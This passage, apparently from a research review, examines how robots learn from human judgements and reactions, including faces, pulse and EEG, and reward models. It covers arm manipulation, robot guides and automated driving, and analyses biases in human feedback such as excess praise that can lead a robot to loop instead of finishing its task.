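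Amin and colleagues instead collect a success label for each attempt and work out what it implies for the individual actions. Their two-armed robot acts in time steps, 50 per second. Each step earns −1, except for the last, which earns 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure. A successful attempt therefore earns more the fewer steps it takes, which rewards speed without a discount factor.

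A neural network learns from these totals to predict the value of any moment, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. The advantage of the next N steps is then

A = (reward during those steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the network predicts that it needs 500 more steps. The table shows what the next second (50 steps) might be worth.

| What happens in the next second | Steps still needed | Advantage |
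|---|---|---|
| A quick, clean fold | 400 | −50 − 400 + 500 = +50 |
| Normal progress | 450 | −50 − 450 + 500 = 0 |
| The shirt slips | 550 | −50 − 550 + 500 = −100 |

The rater never marked the slip, but the network can detect it because, in many other attempts, the robot took longer or failed after a shirt slipped. This solves much of the credit assignment problem that makes frowns and button presses hard to use, but it requires many attempts.

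The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, each with a tag showing whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is running, the policy is given the positive tag, so it produces the kind of action that had that tag in training. Amin and colleagues give every human correction a positive tag, whatever its estimated advantage. This is only safe with skilled operators, because *Q-OIL*'s participants often made corrections that were no better than the robot's own action. Amin and colleagues don't expect even experts' corrections to be consistent in quality.

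The results are among the strongest for robots that learn from human judgements. Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Human corrections contributed to some of these results, but in a separate test with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts increased the number of items folded per hour by 50 per cent without any corrections. People's labels also determined the reported success rates, so any mistake that raters consistently overlooked would have affected both the training and the test.

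### Models that replace the rater

A general reward model is meant to judge many tasks and robots without new examples for each. Lee and colleagues trained one, called RoboReward, to score a video from 1 to 5 against a written instruction. Most of the available recordings showed robots succeeding, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They changed the instructions for some videos, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to show unfinished tasks.

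They added more than 7,000 attempts from RoboArena to these and converted the evaluators' scores to the five levels, so ratings that people had given to evaluate robots became training data. These ratings were not enough on their own, because they all came from one kind of robot arm. When Lee and colleagues left out the artificial failures, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points across all robots, though it hardly changed on RoboArena's attempts.

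Researchers compared 22 models on 2,831 test videos. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, was close behind at 0.691. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. RoboReward's error varied widely, however, and was 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

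The test also makes agreement with people look somewhat better than it is. One person checked each video and saw the proposed score together with an AI model's reasons for it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. If they rejected the score, Lee and colleagues removed the video. The test therefore contains few of the borderline cases that people would be most likely to disagree on.

Training a physical arm is a more demanding test. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that rarely succeeded at either of two tasks and trained it separately with rewards from a person and from each of two models. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. One of the models was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for robotics.

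| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the person's lead over RoboReward is five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be luck. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is larger and fits their errors on the test videos, where Gemini's average error was 0.906. Gemini made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, giving a 5 when the drawer was still closed and a 2 when the arm had opened it.

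The human verdicts also took fairly little effort. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts for each task. That is manageable for one drawer but not for thousands of household tasks, which explains the interest in reward models. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites several other such models from 2025 and 2026, including Robo-Dopamine and Dream2Reward.

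Even with a perfect reward model, people would have to decide what counts as success. Amin and colleagues tested how much this decision matters by having their robot fold an orange T-shirt, which it often folded with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot met this standard 97 per cent of the time. A reward model given only the instruction to fold the shirt might have given the collar-down attempts the highest score.

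## How do reactions differ between handling objects, moving among people and driving?

A person's face can help a robot arm detect its mistakes, but it has been much less useful to robots that guide people through a building or drive them. A robot guide's path predicted people's ratings far better than their faces did. Passengers in automated cars often show nothing on their faces at critical moments. However, drivers' pulse and brain responses have helped train cars to be more cautious in simulation.

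### Following a robot through a warehouse

People watching a robot arm can usually stand still, but people sharing a corridor with a robot have to watch where they are going and may be in its way. Their glances and movements therefore often have nothing to do with how well the robot is navigating. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, give the example of a person who looks down while following a robot, either to watch it or to inspect the space around them.

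SEAN Together is a dataset of people's opinions of a robot guide. Sixty people, most of them university students, put on virtual-reality headsets and followed a simulated robot through a warehouse with obstacles and other pedestrians. They didn't know in advance where the robot was taking them, though a red cross on the floor marked the destination. The robot alternated between driving sensibly for 40 seconds and either spinning in place or going the wrong way for 20 seconds.

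The simulation froze four seconds before and eight seconds after each change of behaviour. At each pause, participants rated the robot's latest behaviour from 1 to 5 for competence, surprise and clarity of intention. The pauses let the researchers collect ratings during the task without disturbing it, which is hard with a physical robot. The dataset has almost 3,000 samples, each combining a participant's ratings with the preceding eight seconds of data on their face and the positions of the robot and everyone nearby. The study later appeared in a journal as *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*.

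### Faces compared with movement

A hundred online annotators tried to guess the participants' ratings for 120 of the samples and earned a bonus for each correct guess. They saw a rendering of the participant's face, a moving map of the robot and the people around it, or both. The map marked the goal, the obstacles and the direction of the participant's gaze. Zhang and colleagues trained several programs to do the same task. The best was usually a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the average error in predicting competence ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

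| Who or what guessed | Face only | Movement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| Human annotators | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Annotators who saw only the face did no better than random guesses, perhaps partly because the face was an avatar's, which could have hidden subtle expressions. The random forest had a smaller error than random guesses, but its F1 score from faces alone was 0.19, compared with 0.18 for guessing, so it can't have learned much about competence. Faces were more informative about surprise, where the F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Adding the face made little difference once the annotators or the random forest had the map.

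The comparison doesn't separate the follower's movements from the robot's, because the map shows both. A robot turning in circles explains a low rating whether or not the follower reacts, so the comparison doesn't show that people express their opinion of a robot by the way they walk.

The programs also predicted exact ratings poorly. For people who weren't in the training data, their average F1 score was 0.25 on the five-point scale and 0.62 when they only had to separate poor performance from the rest. Much of that gain comes from the easier question, because a random guess is right about one time in five with five answers and one time in two with two. Zhang and colleagues still recommend starting with the simpler question, and suggest that a robot could use the answer as an immediate reward, as in TAMER and COACH.

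They then asked passers-by in two indoor spaces at Yale University to follow a physical robot, and 45 agreed. The robot's cameras often didn't capture the followers' faces, so the programs used only movement data. A random forest trained on these people's data predicted low competence ratings with an F1 score of 0.61, and one trained only on virtual-reality data reached 0.56. Each person supplied only about five samples, and the scores varied greatly from person to person, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41.

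### What a bystander can see

An observer has to recognise a mistake to react to it, which is harder when the robot's goal is out of sight. It is easy to see that a gripper is reaching for a mug, but a robot in a corridor could be heading to many places. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Without any signal from the robot, about 14 per cent of the answers were right, roughly what guessing among the six options would achieve. When the robot displayed its intention as text, accuracy rose to about 88 per cent.

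The robot in SEAN Together made obvious mistakes, such as spinning in place. If a robot museum guide took a wrong turn at a normal speed, visitors might not react until they reached a dead end minutes later.

Passers-by may also react to something other than the robot's driving. In *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots* (2024), Gankhuyag, Talay and colleagues steered a delivery robot past 799 pedestrians on a university campus in Austria. They counted 153 smiles and four signs of discomfort. Among people who reacted, the odds of a smile were 72 per cent lower when the robot had no face printed on its front. An angry face drew smiles about as well as a happy one, and several people laughed at it. A reward based on these smiles would have depended more on the printed face than on how the robot moved. With only four signs of discomfort, the robot would also have had almost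 no evidence of what to avoid.

### Changing the robot's motion to raise its rating

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, used the SEAN Together ratings to change what the robot does. A program that learns only correlations might find that people rate the robot higher when they are close to it. Moving the person closer wouldn't necessarily improve the rating, though. Diehl and colleagues therefore specified by hand what causes what. In their model, perceived competence depends on four things:

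- how the robot's distance from the goal changes over eight seconds
- how its direction changes relative to the goal
- how much it turns in total
- which way it faced at the start

The program sorts the changes in distance into 10 typical patterns and the changes in direction into 11, and it divides each of the other two quantities into four ranges. For each of the 1,760 possible combinations, the model estimates the probability that people will rate the robot 4 or 5 for competence. If the probability is low, the program searches for a better combination that requires as few changes as possible.

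Suppose the robot is spinning in place and the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of a good rating. Turning less might raise this to 40 per cent, and turning less while steadily approaching the goal might raise it to 93 per cent. The search stops at the first combination above 90 per cent, and the robot can then follow the typical motion for that combination. There are fewer than two samples per combination on average, so the program ignores combinations that occur five times or fewer in the data to avoid relying on a single generous rating.

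The model predicted competence ratings from the robot's own motion with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for a random forest that also used people's faces. Observers' opinions therefore served only as training data here.

To test the altered motions, Diehl and colleagues showed 80 people online videos of the original and new versions, seen from above. Viewers rated how competent they thought the follower would find the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5. In ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rose from 1.96 to 3.59, or 83 per cent. In ten where it had wrongly predicted a low rating, the average rose from 2.69 to 3.42, or 27 per cent. These percentages are a little misleading because the scale starts at 1 and stops at 5. As a share of the points still available, the gains were 54 per cent and 32 per cent.

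In the second set of scenes, the followers had rated the robot 4 or 5, but viewers gave the same behaviour an average of 2.69. Diehl and colleagues take this to mean that the model finds further cases where an average user would want a correction. It could equally mean that people judge a robot differently when watching from above than when walking behind it. If so, the improved ratings might not carry over to followers.

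The comparison was also fairly easy to win, since much of the robot's bad behaviour was spinning or driving the wrong way, which ordinary navigation software that knew the goal would have avoided. In one of the 20 scenes, the new motion took the robot towards a wall, because the model has no information about walls.

### The same model on a physical robot

In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of the model to help steer a physical service robot around a laboratory and its corridors. Ordinary navigation software drove the robot by default. The model took over for one second at a time when it predicted less than a 50 per cent chance of a good rating for the next eight seconds. The table compares ten routes of each kind, driven with and without the model's help.

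| | Straight | Corner | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent getting closer to the goal, ordinary software | 99% | 72% | 87% |
| Time spent getting closer to the goal, with the model | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Time spent standing still, ordinary software | 1% | 47% | 12% |
| Time spent standing still, with the model | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The model helped most at corners, where the robot hesitated under its ordinary software, although the robot took a less direct path there. On straight routes, the model interfered with driving that was already nearly perfect. It sometimes steered the robot close to a wall or towards one, for the same reason as in the videos.

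Liang and colleagues labelled 57 stretches of the robot's driving themselves and did not collect ratings from people in the corridors. The model agreed closely with their labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). This is good evidence that ratings from virtual reality can help a physical robot recognise when it is hesitating, but weaker evidence that people nearby would like the resulting behaviour. *Bi3* (2026), a dataset of people moving around two kinds of robot in two cultures, warns that an efficient path can mean the robot isn't adjusting its route for people.

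### A reward from drivers' pulse

In a car, the observer sits inside the robot and shares the consequences of its mistakes. Fear should therefore be a useful signal, and it begins before a crash. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four licensed drivers each steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with an optical sensor on one finger. When people are startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the finger. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

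A neural network learned to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the car's camera images. Nobody had to wear a sensor after that, because the network supplied the signal while a program learned to drive. The reward combined this prediction with an ordinary task reward r:

reward = λ · r + (1 − λ) · predicted pulse strength

Depending on the task, r was the car's speed, its distance from the start, or 10 points for reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt and subtracted 10 points.

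Suppose the car is learning to drive fast, with speed also on a scale from 0 to 1. Driving at 0.8 close to a wall might give a predicted pulse strength of 0.3, and driving at 0.5 in the open might give 0.9. With λ = 1, only speed counts, so driving close to the wall gets the higher reward. With λ = 0.25, the reward is 0.43 close to the wall and 0.80 in the open, so the car learns to keep away from the wall long before it has had enough collisions to learn this from them.

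In all three tasks, the car learned faster with a suitable mixture of the pulse and task rewards than with the task reward alone. McDuff and Kapoor judged its safety by how long attempts lasted, since each ended at the first collision. Attempts generally lengthened earlier in training when the pulse had more weight. In the distance task, they didn't lengthen as training went on, because the car also drove faster. When the pulse was the only reward (λ = 0), the car avoided collisions by hardly moving.

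In the speed task, attempts lasted longest when the pulse supplied the whole reward at first and then faded. Its weight in attempt N was 1/N, so by the tenth attempt it was a tenth. With this schedule, the car learned to avoid crashing before it learned to drive fast.

McDuff and Kapoor also tested whether the network had only learned to estimate the distance to the wall. When they replaced the predicted pulse with a reward for keeping away from walls, the car did worse. This suggests the pulse contained other information, such as how dangerous a tight turn felt, though they tried only one formula for distance.

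The evidence comes from only four drivers, and the main results use a network trained on just one of them. That driver found the task very stressful, and their pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. Networks trained on the other three gave similar results. A more basic limitation is that all four were driving, so their pulse may have reflected not only fear but also the effort of steering, which a passenger doesn't have to do.

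### A reward from brain responses at the wheel

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same general idea with EEG. Participants wore 64 electrodes while driving in a virtual-reality simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the main task, they had to stay close behind a car that braked hard at unpredictable moments, knowing that another car was close behind them. Thirty-two people took part, but the analysis covers only 20, because the others got motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the driving.

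The researchers looked for the P3, a positive peak in the EEG about 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected. Unlike the error-related potential, the P3 can occur without anyone making an error. A neural network learned to predict from images of the road whether people would respond strongly, and was right 82 per cent of the time in a set where half the responses were strong.

A program then learned to control a simulated car's accelerator and brake. At every step, it lost p points, where p was the predicted probability of a strong brain response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one point for standing nearly still, and it earned points for keeping a good distance. If following too closely raised p from 0.2 to 0.9, about 143 steps of it would lose the program as many extra points as a collision, ignoring discounting, but the program would start losing them while the car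 could still slow down.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the cars in simulated towns not used in training. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions. They don't list collision rates, but these can be estimated from their safety score, which starts at 1 and drops to 0.6 after a collision. The table is based on the assumption that a route ends at the first collision.

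| Training method | Braking: driving score | Braking: routes with a collision | Left turn: driving score | Left turn: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 | about 85% | 45 | about 80% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 | about 70% | 29 | about 95% |
| Reward model from people's comparisons | 66 | about 50% | 49 | about 73% |
| Reward model from brain responses | 79 | about 40% | 57 | about 58% |

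In the braking task, the brain-based reward clearly improved on ordinary reinforcement learning. Its 13-point lead over pairwise comparisons could easily be luck, because each method was trained only five times and the driving scores had standard deviations of 31 and 39 points. The comparisons took three people about ten hours in total and required no electrodes. All these cars crashed far too often for a real road.

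In some sessions of the experiment, software controlled the speed and participants only had to steer. Their brain responses to sudden braking were much weaker than when they had to brake themselves. A passenger in a self-driving car does even less, so passengers' EEG would probably provide a weaker signal than the signal used to train this reward model. The model is also specific to its driving scenario, and Zhuang and colleagues would need more varied data to make it general.

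### Passengers' discomfort

Researchers who study passengers usually try to detect discomfort. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, put 40 people aged 25 to 84 in a simulated car that drove itself. Six times, the car approached a truck at 100 km/h while the truck was doing 80, and began to brake only nine metres away, about 1.6 seconds before it would have hit the truck. Participants couldn't intervene, but they could report their discomfort continuously with a hand control. A program can compare these reports with bodily signals moment by moment, which makes credit assignment much easier than with a questionnaire after the drive.

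Facial expressions are a poor substitute for the hand control. In *Comfort Assessment in Automated Vehicles*, 15 of 24 passengers showed no detectable facial reaction to a critical event. Software classified eight of the other nine as happy and four as surprised, with some counted as both, and fear was never the dominant expression. Under Arakawa and colleagues' table, where happiness counts as +1, most of the passengers who reacted would have given the car a positive reward for the critical event.

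Bodily signals have a different weakness in that they respond to too many things. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, is a reliable sign of stress. But *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) notes that it responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload, and that heart activity and pupil size have the same problem. Some researchers use these signals to measure motion sickness itself. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity*, for example, tracks it through skin conductance, breathing and heart rate.

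According to *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, 46 per cent of passengers get motion sick, especially when they aren't looking at the road, while drivers rarely do. Suppose a passenger is frightened for one minute of an hour's ride and feels sick for the last 20 minutes, and both fear and sickness raise their skin conductance. If the car received a penalty for every minute of high conductance, 20 of its 21 penalties would fall on driving that hadn't been dangerous. The penalties might still encourage smoother driving, which could reduce the sickness. But sickness builds up over time, so the penalties may come several kilometres after the bends that caused it.

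Workload will also vary more as passengers find other things to do. *A Study on Autonomous Driving Motion Sickness* predicts that people in automated cars will spend more time on other tasks, mostly on screens. In the experiment described in *Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations*, 74 people answered emails on a laptop while a simulated car drove them rather fast towards a stationary truck. The researchers recorded whether they looked up, stopped working or took over. Such actions may be easier to interpret than a change in skin conductance, because people seldom stop working and take over the driving without a reason.

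Passengers' reactions also depend on their past experience. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues, 2023) notes that people are often anxious when they first use an unfamiliar technology, so a manoeuvre that alarms a passenger on their first ride could bore them by their twentieth. The paper also reports that researchers have no standard definition of comfort, which makes it hard to compare discomfort detectors. A later long-term study by Beggiato and colleagues found that discomfort differed strongly between individuals but was fairly stable over time, which favours calibrating a car to its regular passenger over training it on an average passenger.

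### Comparing the three domains

The table compares the three domains. E marks a point that rests on experiments, and I marks an inference from how the tasks work.

| | Handling objects | Moving among people | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon is an error visible? | At once if something drops, later if the error unfolds gradually (E) | At once if the robot spins, but often late if it takes a wrong turn (I) | Danger is often visible before any harm, and drivers react to it early (E) |
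| Is the observer watching? | Closely in the laboratory, on and off in a hallway (E) | Most passers-by look at the robot (E), and a follower has to keep watching (I) | Drivers have to, but passengers may be busy with a screen (I) |
| What is at stake for the observer? | Usually a delay or a spoiled drink (I) | Getting lost, blocked or bumped into (I) | Their own safety (I) |
| Which signal carries most? | What people say, with some help from the face (E) | The robot's path relative to its goal, which isn't a reaction at all (E) | Pulse and brain responses did better than faces, but in different experiments (E), so the ranking is uncertain (I) |
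| What does a false alarm cost? | A short pause and a question (E) | More standing still (E), possibly in someone's way (I) | Needless braking, perhaps with another car close behind (I) |

The stakes are all marked as inference because the experiments mostly removed them. A car in a driving simulator can't hurt anyone, and neither can a virtual robot. Reactions might be stronger and clearer on a real road, or people might get used to the car and stop paying attention. The first column describes ordinary objects. With a surgical robot, the patient would bear the consequences of a mistake or a needless stop.

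When a robot responds to people's reactions live, the domains differ most in how serious false alarms are. A detector that wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct actions, like the one in the earlier example, will raise about 72 false alarms an hour if it checks every five seconds. An assembly robot that asked 72 unnecessary questions an hour would be irritating, but a car that braked that often without reason would be dangerous.

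This is a good argument for the approach of McDuff and Kapoor, and of Zhuang and colleagues, who recorded people's reactions first, trained a network to predict them from the view of the road, and let the car practise in simulation. A false alarm then makes the reward less accurate but doesn't make a real car brake. However, the car learns from what a few people felt in one simulator, and it can't detect when its current passenger is frightened.

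These differences between domains are mixed up with differences in method. The navigation and driving experiments each recorded people in a single domain, using different sensors and different kinds of error. Cui and colleagues came closer to measuring one signal across domains. Their network, trained on reactions to the taxi game, could also rank a physical arm's attempts at sorting cans, which suggests that facial reactions to a driving game and to a handling task have something in common. But those observers had money at stake, and the network didn't classify their faces by named emotion, unlike the software that labelled the alarmed passengers as happy. The passengers' faces may have seemed uninformative because they were in a car, or because the software was looking for named emotions. To find out, researchers would have to record the same people with the same sensors as they watched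 a robot arm, followed a robot guide and rode in an automated car.

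## In which directions does human feedback err?

People often praise a learning machine more than they criticise it, and their faces tend to become less expressive as a session goes on. They also use praise to comment on what the learner has just done, whereas many learning methods treat it as a reward to accumulate. More feedback doesn't correct these errors, and generous praise can teach a robot never to finish its task. There is less evidence about the effects of a robot's appearance or an observer's culture.

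### Random and systematic errors

Suppose an observer rates a robot arm's grasps, and each rating is typically off by 0.5 in a random direction. The average of 100 ratings is off by about 0.05, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.005. But if the observer also rates every grasp 0.3 too high, that systematic error stays in the average no matter how many ratings the arm collects.

Systematic errors aren't always harmful. Adding 0.3 to every rating doesn't change which grasp has the highest average, so a robot that learned with TAMER would still choose the right one. The error matters if it is larger for some actions than for others, as when a brain decoder produces more false alarms after surprising moves. It also matters if an engineer compares two robots and one's observers rate more generously than the other's, or if a robot adds up its feedback over a task that ends.

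### More praise than punishment

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed experiments in which people trained simulated learners. In one by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the learner was usually at its worst. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than punishment overall. The 45 included eight people whose Tetris programs couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

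To see why this can be a problem, suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, and a kind observer gives it +1 at every step. The attempt ends when the cup is on the shelf. If the arm finishes in ten steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 9.56

If the arm instead circles in front of the shelf for ever and the observer keeps praising it, the total is

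1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

An arm that maximises this total will never put the cup down. The observer could try to prevent this with a bonus B for finishing. When the arm is one step from the shelf, finishing is worth 1 + B and circling is worth 1/(1 − γ), so B has to be more than γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Value of circling for ever | Bonus that finishing must exceed |
|---|---|---|
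| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 1 | Unlimited | No bonus is enough |

A robot trained on human praise can earn more reward by repeating praised actions than by finishing its task. Knox and Stone first described this trap in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and call it the positive circuits problem. Few people would press a "good" button 99 extra times when the robot finishes to make up the difference. The problem would be less severe if praise faded as the robot improved, as COACH assumes.

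### Ways out of the trap

Knox and Stone tested the trap with 42 online participants, who taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Participants pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it, and the software continually worked out the best policy for the feedback received so far. Failures therefore had more to do with the robot's objective than with how well it learned.

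The robots did worse the more weight they gave future feedback. With a discount factor of γ = 0, they were significantly more likely to reach the goal the maximum five times than with γ = 0.9 or 1. Feedback from 35 of the 42 participants gave at least one loop more praise than punishment, so a robot with γ = 1 could have repeated that loop forever. Even among the participants who mostly punished, half created such a loop.

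Knox and Stone also reused recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car. With γ = 1, all 19 programs had the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. These failing programs collected more predicted praise than programs that reached the top. This test may exaggerate the problem, because the people had trained programs with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to a program that circled.

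People do adapt to some extent. In the grid experiment, two thirds of participants gave mostly positive feedback, but most of those whose robots had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One person whose robot had a γ of 0.9 reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

The simplest remedy is to ignore future feedback, as TAMER does with γ = 0, but the observer then has to teach every step. Another is to make all feedback negative, so that every extra step lowers the robot's total reward. Knox and Stone reject this because the robot could then increase its total by ending the attempt early in any way, including failure. For example, an arm could drop the cup if that took fewer steps than reaching the shelf.

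A third remedy is to hide the ending from the robot. When it reaches the goal, the software moves it back to the start and keeps counting feedback as if nothing had ended. In the cup example, finishing and circling are then both worth 100, and any extra praise for reaching the shelf makes finishing the better choice. Knox and Stone tried this with 107 people. Robots with γ = 0.99 did about as well as those with γ = 0 and learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the shortest route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal. None with a γ of 0 or 0.7 did, which suggests they had learned a series of moves rather than where the goal was.

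The remedy worked well partly because the grid was so small that the software could update the value of every square about 40 times per move. Larger tasks require software that mainly updates the values of situations close to the robot's current one. When Knox and Stone used such a method on the same grid, the robot needed an average of 272 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 93 when it updated every square. They suspect praise was again the cause. Praise had already raised the values of some squares near the robot, while distant ones still had their starting value of 0, so the robot tended to stay where it was.

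A physical arm has far more than 30 states. Knox and Stone recommend a low γ for current applications, but all their tests were in simulation.

### A cute face and a first impression

If people are generous to learners, they may be even more generous to appealing ones. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested this with 14 people and a robot that had to pick up a soft toy and put it in a marked place. A tablet on the robot showed either a cute face, with large eyes low on the screen, or a plain one, with small eyes higher up. Each participant watched four pre-recorded attempts by each version, two good and two bad. They could press one key for praise and another for criticism at any time.

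People found the cute face cuter, as intended, rating it 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness against 2.79 for the plain one. The cute version received on average 2.65 positive presses for every negative one, and the plain version received 1.71. These ratios correspond to about 73 and 63 per cent positive presses, although half the attempts failed.

The difference could easily be luck. The p-value was 0.061 in a test for an increase only, and would be about 0.12 in a test for a difference in either direction. Eggers and colleagues acknowledge in their results that they can't confirm the effect, but claim a statistical impact in their conclusion. Ratios are also unstable when people press few negative keys. Someone who gives six positive presses and two negative ones has a ratio of 3, and one fewer negative press would double it. The robot's gripper also stopped working during part of the study, which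 lowered some people's opinion of the robot, though their feedback followed a similar pattern.

The order of viewing may also matter. On average, participants rated the first robot they saw 3.86 out of 5 overall and the second 3.35. These ratings were opinions of the robot in general, not presses about its work, and with 14 people the gap is again uncertain. The cuteness ratings suggest that people judged the second robot against the first. The cute face scored 0.57 points higher than the plain one among people seeing their first robot, and 1.86 points higher among those seeing their second.

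Equal numbers of participants saw each face first, so order can't explain the average difference between the two versions. This precaution takes little effort in any evaluation. If an engineer always showed the old policy first and the new one second, a preference for whichever robot people saw first could hide an improvement.

The consequences for training are less clear. If a cute face raises the feedback for every action equally, a robot that ignores future feedback will still choose the right actions. If it mainly makes people forgive mistakes, the gap in feedback between good and bad actions shrinks and the robot learns more slowly.

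Eggers and colleagues propose a version of TAMER that turns some of an observer's praise into criticism when the observer seems too generous. In a small simulated world where two thirds of the feedback was positive, this version did better than ordinary TAMER, though it still hadn't achieved a positive score after ten attempts. But the method recognises undeserved praise by comparing it with the task's true reward, and a robot that already had this reward would have much less need of an observer.

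### Reactions that change over a session

People can react less strongly to the same event the fourth or fifth time. *REACT* contains recordings of 72 people who each played six games of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot. The robot kept to its own side of the screen in the first two games. In each of the next two it crossed over three times to help, and in each of the last two it crossed over once, near the end. The researchers added up the activity of all facial action units during these crossings as a rough measure of how expressive people were.

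Faces were less active during visits in the last two games than in the middle two. This may reflect habituation, but the robot's behaviour had also changed. In the last two games, it came to help only after destroying all the enemies on its own side, and people may have been less pleased by late help. Expressiveness also fell between the first visit in the third game and the last visit in the fourth, which is a fairer comparison because the robot was following the same strategy in both.

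The other *REACT* recordings show 40 people sitting for a robot photographer that took six pictures of each person. Before each picture, the robot performed four actions, such as telling a joke or turning its face away. People became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions, but the correlation was weak. Within each set of four actions, they became more expressive, perhaps because they were getting ready to smile for the camera. A program that corrected only for a steady decline would not account for this rise.

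Fatigue and frustration can also change reactions. In the dance lessons that Hayes and colleagues studied, two people turned to another object during a demonstration after the robot had made a mistake, and three told the researcher that they were frustrated. Some participants smiled at the robot's first mistake and seemed amused, but reacted negatively to another. A fixed rule that treats smiles as approval would have rewarded the first mistake and penalised the next.

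Deliberate praise fades too, but not necessarily because people are tired. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 37 people train a virtual dog over eight simulated days. Praise for correct steps declined from the third day on, but people were evidently still paying attention, because their estimates of the dog's ability closely tracked its real ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. In a longer version, after the dog had done everything right for a week, praise for a correct step had fallen to roughly 0.4 on a scale that ended at 1.

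A detector can allow for changes in how a person reacts by comparing each reaction with that person's recent ones, but this risks hiding real changes in the robot's performance. Suppose an arm gets 20 of every 100 grasps wrong, and an observer frowns at 60 per cent of these errors and never otherwise, so 12 times per 100 grasps. If this drops to six, the arm may have halved its errors, or it may be making as many as before while the observer frowns at only 30 per cent of them.

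To find out which, an engineer could occasionally have the arm deliberately repeat a known harmless mistake and see whether the observer still frowns. The crash-cart experiment suggests that a memory of earlier interactions also helps a detector. With such a memory, a detector could have correctly interpreted the reactions of returning coffee customers when the robot finally got something right.

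### Differences between observers

Hayes and colleagues found that some people react far more visibly than others, so a simple count of frowns would give expressive people far more influence. For example, if a robot gets one action in five wrong, an expressive observer who frowns at 60 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of correct actions would frown 20 times per 100 actions on average. A reserved observer who frowns at 12 per cent of errors and 2 per cent of correct actions would frown only 4 times, although 60 per cent of each observer's frowns would be at errors.

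| | Probability of an error after a frown | Probability of an error after no frown |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive observer | 60% | 10% |
| Reserved observer | 60% | 18% |

A frown is equally strong evidence of an error from the expressive observer and the reserved one, because both are six times as likely to frown at an error as at a correct action. A blank face from the expressive observer suggests that the action was correct, but one from the reserved observer barely changes the robot's initial 20 per cent estimate of the probability of an error.

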